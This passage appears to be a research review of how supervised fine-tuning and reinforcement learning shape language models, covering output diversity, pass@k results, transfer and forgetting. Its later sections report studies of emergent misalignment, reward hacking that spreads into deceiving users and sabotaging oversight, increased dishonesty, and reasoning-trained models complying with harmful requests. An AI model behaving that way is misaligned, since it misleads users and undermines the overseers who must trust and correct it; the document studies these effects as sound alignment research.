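SFT trains a model to match the distribution of its demonstrations, even if that distribution is narrow. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Karouzos and colleagues think the similarity of these examples caused the large loss of variety at SFT, and they recommend using more teachers. They did not test this by changing only the number of teachers. The instruct version's data came from more sources, but it also lacked reasoning traces and included other kinds of task, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of using more teachers.

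An experiment ruled out one other explanation for the loss of variety, that writing a chain of thought forces the model towards the same answer each time. When the reasoning models had to answer without a chain of thought, accuracy fell by as much as 32% but variety did not recover.

Preference training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β), so answers with exactly the same reward keep their relative probabilities, but small differences in reward can have large effects. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 7.4.

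Such differences can come from the raters' liking for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. Responses that a base model considered more probable tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. The researchers represent this by adding a term to the true reward:

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

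Here π_ref is again the starting model, and α is the strength of the bias. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the solution for the best model gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose three jokes are equally good and the starting model tells them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, then γ is 3. Raising each probability to the power of 3 gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum, 0.160, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The chance that two requests produce the same joke rises from 38% to 64%, even though the jokes are equally good.

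More ratings would not remove the bias, because even a perfect reward model would reproduce it. The size of the bias is less certain. Two responses can be equally correct but not equally clear, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a preference for good writing. The formula also predicts that a stronger KL penalty (a larger β) preserves more variety, but Kirk and colleagues found the opposite. Actual training does not necessarily reach the ideal solution that the formula describes.

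Models keep some of the variety that training suppresses. Zhang and colleagues asked models to write five responses with a probability for each, instead of one response. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that nothing done when the model is used can fix the problem on its own, but they tested this by switching off the chain of thought, which is a much narrower test than changing the request.

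### Does RL add ability or only reliability?

Narrowing is also central to a dispute about RL with checkable rewards, which reliably improves first-attempt accuracy. The question is whether it lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve. Researchers test this by allowing many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

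$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The test score is an average over problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. The RL model scores higher with one attempt per problem (45% against 26%), but the base model scores higher with 256 attempts (99.7% against 50%).

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one science and maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The researchers concluded that RL mostly makes the model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. In support of this, they showed that the base model gave high probability to the RL model's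 solutions, though they checked only two problems.

One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the RL model led the base model at every k up to 1,024 on two sets of competition problems. It showed no improvement on the science and maths test where Yue and colleagues had found the 9-point gap.

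Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time, and 20% of attempts are sound. The average reward is 0.42, so sound attempts score above average and training makes them more likely. The model could already reason soundly in a fifth of its attempts, so this does not show that it gained a new ability. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the reversals in programming, where solutions had to pass a set of tests. In maths, Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved from an easy set, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them.

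Another reply is that the early RL runs were too short. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for longer and on more kinds of task, and reported gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Those gains alone do not show whether training increased the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, found that many published reversals could be due to chance. Yang retested nine RL models, including four that Yue and colleagues used, and found no reversal that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison, because base models reached the limit more often. With the same model and 1,000 problems, Yang found no reversal at a limit of 8,000 tokens but a statistically supported one at 32,000.

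Yang then tested models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit. Two RL models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them from a prolonged run, scored 8 and 11 points higher than their base model with one attempt per problem, but 2 points lower with 128. For two models with 7 billion parameters, the evidence did not support a loss. Some RL models therefore do fall behind their base model when given many attempts, but the gap is small and RL does not always produce it.

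The losses came from a few problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After prolonged RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Across the test, the trained model kept repeating a wrong answer on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, but it improved on most equally hard ones. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to the problems with repeated wrong answers, the model usually failed to finish them correctly.

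Exact reweighting can't cause this, because it always raises the odds of a right answer over a wrong one. Actual training uses only a few attempts per problem. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is an 85% chance (0.98⁸) that all eight fail. Common RL methods compare attempts within such a group, so a group of failures provides no information about how to solve that problem. Meanwhile, updates from other problems still change the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also found losses on problems that the base model solved only occasionally, and avoided many of them by protecting those problems during training.

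Other recent results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised Qwen3-14B's first-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), the model trained with standard RL lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that the base model had not solved. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small OLMo 2 model on GSM8K. Its score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They still attribute the improvement to better use of existing knowledge, because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems.

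Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, so a test with that limit would usually record a failure. If RL then raises the success rate to 50%, the model was technically able to solve the problem before RL, but users would almost never have seen it do so.

Demonstrations can supply solutions that a model would hardly ever sample. Yang trained copies of one small maths model in different ways and tested them on 3,000 new problems. Four RL versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts per problem and were still behind at 4,096, whereas an SFT version stayed ahead throughout. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. SFT can increase the number of problems a model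 can solve, even though it often makes its answers to a given prompt more alike.

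## How imitation and reinforcement learning differ in transfer and forgetting

SFT and RL also differ in how they affect performance on tasks outside the training data. In 2025, several research groups reported that skills learned through RL transfer better to other tasks than skills learned through SFT, and that RL preserves more of the model's earlier skills. Later experiments found that SFT's results depend heavily on the demonstrations, the length of training and the strength of the model.

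### The two gradients

Jiang and colleagues set out the gradients of the SFT loss and of the expected reward in RL:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here y* is the demonstrated response. SFT moves against the first gradient to lower the loss, and RL moves along the second to raise the reward. Both use ∇ log π_θ(y | x), the direction that makes a response y more likely. SFT applies it to the demonstration, however unlikely the model is to write it, while RL applies it to responses the model has just sampled, in proportion to their reward.

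Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for courteous cooking answers and 0 for all others. If one in ten of the model's answers is courteous, RL makes such answers more common. If none are courteous, every reward is zero and RL does not change the model, whereas SFT could start teaching courtesy with the first demonstration.

Many of the RL experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The result, called the advantage, is negative for below-average responses, so training makes those less likely.

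Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote the SFT step as an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The symbol **1**[y = y*] is 1 if the response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The equation holds because the average multiplies each response by its probability, which cancels the denominator. SFT is therefore equivalent to RL that rewards only exact copies of the demonstration and weights them by 1/probability. For example, if the model would write the demonstration once in a million attempts, the weight is one million.

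Wu and colleagues blame this weight for SFT's weaker generalisation, arguing that it makes gradients excessively large. This is somewhat overstated, because the tiny chance of sampling the response cancels out the huge weight. The weight still affects how strongly SFT trains on different tokens. When SFT trains on a token with probability p, it raises the token's score in the output layer in proportion to 1 − p, rather than the p(1 − p) it would be without the weight.

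| Probability of the token | Push in SFT | Push without the 1/p weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

SFT pushes hardest on the tokens that the model finds least likely. Without the weight, those tokens would have almost no influence.

### Reweighting the demonstrations

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, removes the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability:

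$$L_{\text{DFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\big)\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\right]$$

The stop-gradient operator sg treats the probability in front of the logarithm as a constant. Since p times the gradient of log p equals the gradient of p, DFT in effect maximises the tokens' probabilities instead of their logarithms.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked maths solutions raised its average accuracy on five test sets from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT, close to the 32.0% that GRPO reached. On factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, but DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT hardly trains on answers the model does not know, because the model gives them low probability.

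Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, point out that a low probability is ambiguous. A demonstrated token may be unlikely because it is an arbitrary choice of words, or because it is exactly what the demonstration should teach. To separate these cases, they measure how much the prompt helps to predict the token. A frozen copy of the starting model gives the token a probability of p₀ with the prompt and p₀⁻ without it, and sees the earlier part of the response both times. The token's score is

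$$c=\frac{\log p_0-\log p_0^-}{-\log p_0^-}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Its weight in the loss is then

$$w=\frac{p\,(e^{c/\lambda}-1)}{1+p\,(e^{c/\lambda}-1)}$$

where p is the token's probability under the current model, and λ, set to 0.3, limits how far each step moves the model. Suppose that the number 37 in a worked solution has a probability of 0.01 without the question and 0.5 with it. Its score is 0.85, and its initial weight is 0.89. If the word "the" is equally likely with and without the question, its score and weight are zero.

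With 30,000 maths demonstrations, this method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 17.2% to 38.5%, compared with 19.7% for SFT and 31.7% for DFT. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 31.5%, slightly above the 28.0% and 30.5% of two RL methods. The gains in programming were smaller, with a score of 35.4% against 32.8% for SFT.

These gains probably come mostly from making better use of what the model already knows. The small model reached 28.9% with 1,000 demonstrations and never exceeded 31.5% with up to 100,000. The weight still depends on p. If the question makes a token ten times as likely, but only from 0.0001 to 0.001, its weight is 0.0013, hardly more than the 0.001 it would have in DFT. The method may therefore share DFT's weakness with unknown facts, which the maths and programming tests would not reveal.

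Reweighting can also reduce the number of problems a model can solve. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 55.6% of the maths problems at least once in 16 attempts. DFT lowered this share to 51.1%, even though it nearly doubled the accuracy of single attempts. Gu and colleagues' method raised the share solved at least once to 63.5%.

### A card game and a walk through the city

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) is the best-known comparison of transfer. Chu, Zhai and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then trained it further with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each.

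One of their tasks was a card game in which the model has to combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow route instructions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast", and was then tested with "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rule. The researchers also changed what the model saw, by replacing black cards with red ones, or New York with other cities.

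| Change between training and test | Before | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values (text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values (images) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New direction words (text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New direction words (images) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

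RL improved every score, while more SFT lowered them all. Accuracy with the new direction words was 1.3%, worse than random guessing among four options, so the model probably kept answering with compass directions.

In training, a model would get full marks whether it read the card values from the prompt or always counted a king as 10, so the RL reward did not favour either approach. RL may have done better because the starting model already followed the stated rule to some extent, and rewarding its own correct answers did not train it to stop. The demonstrations, by contrast, trained it to reproduce particular texts in which a king was always worth 10.

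RL's gains in these experiments depended partly on a checker, which flagged wrong answers and let the model try again. RL improved the score with the new card values by 6.0 percentage points when the model had ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points when it had one. RL also needed the initial SFT. When the researchers applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed, because the model wrote long, rambling responses and the checker could not extract an answer from them. When they started from a model with too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rule.

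### When longer training restores transfer

Unlike that study, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested demonstrations with a long chain of thought. The researchers had Qwen3-32B write a long chain of thought and a final solution for each of 20,480 maths problems, and kept only the responses with the right answer. They then trained several base models, mainly Qwen3-14B, on these responses for eight epochs, or 640 updates.

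After one epoch, the results fitted the slogan. Qwen3-14B was much better at maths, but had improved little in programming and science and had become worse at following instructions. Over the next seven epochs, most of the scores that had dipped rose above the base model's. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems, from 44.1% to 63.3% on hard science questions and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval's checkable instructions. Researchers who stopped after one epoch would have missed most of this transfer.

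Response length did the opposite, rising sharply at first and then falling. Early in training, the model wrote very long responses that kept returning to unproductive approaches. Later, its reasoning was shorter and more accurate. The model seems to have copied the length of the demonstrations before it learned to reason well.

Seeing the same examples repeatedly helped. The researchers compared eight passes over 2,500 examples with one pass over 20,000, each with 640 updates of 32 examples. Training on the smaller set gave 61.7% on competition maths, against 48.0% for the larger set, 51.7% against 45.4% in programming, and 59.9% against 46.8% in science. This is stronger evidence for repetition than InstructGPT's benefit from extra epochs, because the total amount of training was the same. The main run, with eight passes over the full set, did better still, with 66.0% on competition maths,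 but it also used 256 examples per update, so the larger batches may explain some of its advantage over the smaller set.

Ren and colleagues doubled the training to 16 epochs to see when a model would overfit, and found that this took much more aggressive training than usual. Most scores held steady or kept improving as long as the learning rate decayed as before. With a constant learning rate, some scores on other subjects fell late in training. When they also doubled that rate, scores fell broadly, even in maths, and responses grew longer again.

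### Which demonstrations transfer

Ren and colleagues also kept the training schedule the same and changed the data. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Training data | Competition maths | Programming | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
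| Human-written solutions to the same problems | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| A number game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Most of the improvement in maths, programming and science came from the reasoning itself. Learning a tidy answer format explains only a small part of it, because the model would have learned that from the solutions without the reasoning too. Training on the human-written solutions, which were short, of mixed quality and sometimes missing steps, made the model worse at almost everything.

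That result complicates the case for DFT, because Wu and colleagues trained on an earlier collection of the same kind. Some of DFT's advantage over SFT may come from ignoring the worst parts of poor demonstrations, and the advantage might be smaller with better demonstrations.

In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, much as in the card game of Chu and colleagues. The demonstrations contain almost no mathematical knowledge, but they show how to try an approach, check it and go back. SFT on Countdown improved the model's performance in programming and science as well as maths, so training on a narrow task can improve skills outside it.

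Two other 2026 studies attribute much of the gap between SFT and RL to data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the SFT examples, which narrows the gap in models that process images. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), SFT worked much better with responses from a mixture of sources than with responses from a single larger model. It also transferred much better when the SFT set had as many correct responses as RL had used. Matching the number matters because RL usually samples several responses to each prompt, whereas an SFT set may contain only one.

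### Stronger models and weaker safeguards

The same demonstrations helped stronger models more than weaker ones. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the maths set. The largest improved broadly, the middle two improved less, and the smallest improved little or got worse on every test, including maths. The smaller models also kept writing very long responses. Size was not the only factor. After training on the Countdown data, Qwen3-14B gained almost 14 points on a standard maths test, while InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker base model, gained less than one.

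Some of what the stronger models learned was undesirable. After training on the maths problems with long reasoning, all three models tested complied with harmful requests much more often. Training on the same problems and solutions without the reasoning caused a much smaller change. Justifications for answering, such as an educational purpose, appeared in the models' chains of thought in 67.3% of responses after training with the reasoning, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training.

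Ren and colleagues suggest that the training strengthened a general habit of working around obstacles, including reasons to refuse. Justifications and harmful answers became more common together, with a correlation of 0.98 across saved copies of the model. This does not establish that the justifications caused the harmful answers, since both could result from the same change.

The researchers also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same base model, prompts and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, two in maths and three in other subjects. They do not conclude that SFT is generally superior, because GRPO is sensitive to its settings and the two methods used different amounts of compute. SFT also had the advantage of training on solutions from a larger model.

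### Features that SFT and RL change

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models for the difference. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same maths data, some with SFT and others with RL. They then used a sparse crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes several models with one shared set of features. If a feature matters for reconstructing the trained model's activity but not the base model's, training probably created it.

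Most features appeared in both the base and trained models. SFT added many features that were almost exclusive to the trained model and weakened many others, while RL did little of either. The set of the 50 most distinctive features was largely settled early in SFT, but in RL it changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until near the end of training.

The models' scores were consistent with this. SFT lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on common-sense questions from 77.6% to 30.1%, while RL left it at 76.1%. RL also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the same test from 20.1% to 50.5%, but this gain is less impressive than it appears. Each question has five options, so the base model had scored no better than guessing. A model of that size had probably already learned many of the answers, and RL may simply have made it better at giving them in the required format.

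Shi and colleagues then collected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model on five tests. They found 50 such features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Switching them off made the RL models get 14% to 46% of these questions wrong. Setting them to a high value in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the earlier mistakes.

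The larger effects suggest that RL uses knowledge the base model already had. The smaller ones are harder to interpret, because an intervention that merely made the model choose at random among four options would correct a quarter of the model's mistakes. The fairest comparison would be with equally strong changes to randomly chosen features.

SFT on short or poor demonstrations, with few epochs or a weak model, often ties a skill to its training format, and RL is less likely to do so. This is not true of SFT in general, because Ren and colleagues obtained broad transfer with the ordinary SFT loss. RL's transfer also depends on starting with a model that sometimes succeeds at the task.

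### Forgetting is different from failed transfer

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of abilities that a model had before training. Failed transfer means only that a new skill does not extend to other tasks. A model trained to give courteous answers about cooking shows failed transfer if its answers about car repairs remain curt, and forgetting if it can no longer diagnose a flat battery.

By this definition, many of the failures that Chu and colleagues reported are also cases of forgetting. Their model scored 80.8% with "left" and "right" before the additional SFT, so it lost an existing ability when its score fell to 1.3%. The increase in harmful answers after maths training is a similar loss, since the base models had often refused harmful requests. To distinguish forgetting from poor transfer, a developer has to test the model before training as well as after.

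### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared forgetting in SFT and RL when both had learned a new task equally well. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings and recorded the best trade-offs between new and old skills. The language models' old skills included common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. Models trained with RL improved on the new tasks with almost no loss of old skills, even without a KL penalty. SFT's gains came with substantial losses, and in maths even a small gain came with a large loss.

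The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best was the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

A developer can calculate this without examples of the old tasks, which is useful because nobody has a complete list of what a language model can do.

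To test the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting thoroughly, the researchers used a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. The new task was to say whether a digit was even or odd. The network could answer with any digit of the right kind, so 4, 8 and 0 were all correct for a picture of a 4. The researchers trained the network on this task alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and the same curve fitted both SFT and RL. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

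Other measures did worse in the digit experiment. Changes in the weights explained 34% to 58% of the variation, and changes in internal activity explained 52% to 55%. Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues found that penalising KL divergence protected old facts, but penalising the distance the weights moved did not. Shenfeld and colleagues also traced an earlier claim that RL changes only a few weights to a rounding effect. When they stored the weights more precisely, RL changed them throughout the network and the model performed the same.

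If distance from the starting model causes the forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels are close to what the model already does. Suppose any even digit is a correct answer for a picture of a 4, and the starting network assigns a probability of 0.60 to 4, 0.19 to 8, 0.01 to 0 and 0.20 in total to the odd digits. The closest distribution that is always correct removes the odd digits and rescales the rest to 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01. Its KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.8), or 0.22. Always answering 0 is equally correct, but has a divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.61.

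The researchers calculated such minimum-distance labels, which they call oracle labels, for the digit task. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network caused about as much as RL. Forgetting therefore depended more on which correct answers the network was trained on than on the training method.

### Why RL tends to stay close

A developer who samples from a model and keeps only the correct responses is removing the wrong answers from its distribution and rescaling the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that the resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original model of any distribution that is always correct. RL with a reward of 1 or 0 moves the model slightly towards this distribution at each step. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, RL ends at the correct distribution closest to the starting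 model. SFT instead moves the model towards whichever correct answers the demonstrations contain, however far those are from the model's own answers.

The proof requires that if a model can represent two distributions, it can also represent any mixture of them, which is not generally true of neural networks. The proof also concerns the divergence of the trained model from the starting one, D_KL(π ‖ π₀), while the measure that best predicts forgetting is the reverse, D_KL(π₀ ‖ π). This made little difference in the digit experiment, where D_KL(π ‖ π₀) explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

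A rival explanation is that RL forgets less because it learns from its mistakes. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this view to Lai and colleagues (2025). To test it, they trained models on the chemistry questions in four ways:

| | Learns from correct responses only | Also learns from incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own current responses | RL with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed outside responses | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

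The model forgot little when trained with either method in the top row, and much more with either method in the bottom row. Learning from incorrect responses made little difference, which is evidence against the rival explanation, at least for this task and a model of this size.

### A second test with a weaker correlation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that on-policy data protect old skills. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, then measured the average loss of performance on other tasks. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement. REINFORCE is a simple RL method that does not compare each reward with an average.

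| New task | SFT: gain / loss | REINFORCE: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

SFT on Countdown also reduced the model's win rate against GPT-4 in a test of general chat from 41.6% to zero, while the GRPO model's win rate was 42.0%.

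Chen and colleagues instead describe Lai and colleagues' account as a claim about how the advantage is calculated. Models trained with REINFORCE, which does not use an advantage, forgot little. This counts against that version of the account too, although the models' small gain on Countdown makes the comparison less informative. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

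They found less support for the law proposed in *RL's Razor*. For two of the smaller models, GRPO always had a lower KL divergence and a smaller loss than SFT. But across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and loss was only 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation in loss. One Qwen model lost 14.0 points with a divergence of 3.0, while a Llama model trained with GRPO lost nothing with a divergence of 70.6.

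The relationship may look weak partly because the analysis combines tasks with very different divergences, which were often in the hundreds on Countdown but less than about 60 on the other tasks. But the relationship also failed within a single task. When the smallest Llama model learned general knowledge, SFT on its own earlier responses produced a lower divergence than SFT on a larger model's (39.3 against 48.4), yet a greater loss (34.6 points against 28.9). KL divergence therefore seems to be a useful warning sign, but not a reliable measure of how much a model has forgotten.

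The large amount of forgetting after SFT on the model's own responses is surprising for another reason. The researchers sampled five responses to each prompt from the starting model and kept the correct ones. In theory, these samples come from the correct distribution closest to the starting model, so training on them should hardly change it. A likely explanation is that five samples represent the full distribution poorly. Over two epochs, the model can fit those particular texts and become much less likely to give other correct responses. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more epochs.

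### How fresh the responses need to be

Chen and colleagues also used a simple simulation to study when RL protects old skills. They represented a model's behaviour as one or two bell curves on a line, with an old skill in one place and a new skill in another. A model with one curve had to move it away from the old skill to learn the new one, and RL then lost slightly more of the old skill than SFT did (0.70 against 0.64, where 1 is the whole skill). With two curves, RL could move one to the new skill and leave the other in place, whereas SFT also took probability from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the old skill. The researchers think language models are more like the second case, because they already have many kinds of behaviour. When the researchers moved the new skill further away, RL began to forget too.

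Real models forgot little even when the responses did not come from the latest version at every step. Chen and colleagues had Qwen models generate new responses at the start of each epoch and trained them on the correct ones with SFT. The models were about as accurate on the new task as with ordinary SFT, or more so, and forgot little or nothing. Models trained with SFT on responses saved from an RL run forgot only slightly more than models trained with RL. A developer could use the first approach to teach courtesy by sampling cooking answers from the current model, training on the courteous ones for an epoch and then sampling again. If none of the first answers were courteous, the developer would have to start with outside demonstrations.

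## Why narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Besides making a model forget things it could already do, narrow training can add new behaviour on subjects absent from the training data. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes harmful much more widely.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with ordinary Python code and the assistant supplies code with a hidden security flaw. They then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do if they ruled the world. Some answers praised dictators or recommended crimes.

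*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, compared with 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The lower figure better indicates how common the behaviour was, because nobody had picked those questions for their results. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence; the coherence threshold excluded gibberish.

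In the most informative control, users asked for the same flawed code for a security course. Training on these examples produced little broad misalignment, so the effect must depend on the context in which the assistant supplied the code as well as on the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o put robbing a bank first in a list of ways to make money quickly. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only once three quarters of the examples were bad.

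The effect can occur in small models and after small updates. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and also after training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter.

### Reward hacking and old bird names

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking learned through RL on realistic coding tasks can lead to other misconduct. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a milder effect. A model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight, even though it gave no misaligned answers to their main set of questions.

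The side effects are not always harmful. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites its answer that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset meant to teach business skills made a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, more dishonest. This side effect was discovered only after the model's release, and Anthropic used the finding to improve the post-training of Opus 4.8.

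### The broad lesson may be easier to learn

A model could fit the insecure-code data by learning only to write bad code. Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (ICLR 2026) argued that this narrow solution is harder to learn than a general one. They compared the two solutions by efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the general solution also reached a lower loss on the narrow training data.

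In the earlier example of the smallest update, using a strong feature was more efficient because it needed a smaller change to the weights than using a weak one. If "this answer is harmful" is a strong feature of the training examples and "this answer is harmful and about medicine" is a weak one, gradient descent will mostly use the first. Stability is a separate advantage. Small changes to the weights barely raise the loss of a stable solution, so random variation in the training updates is less likely to move the model away from it.

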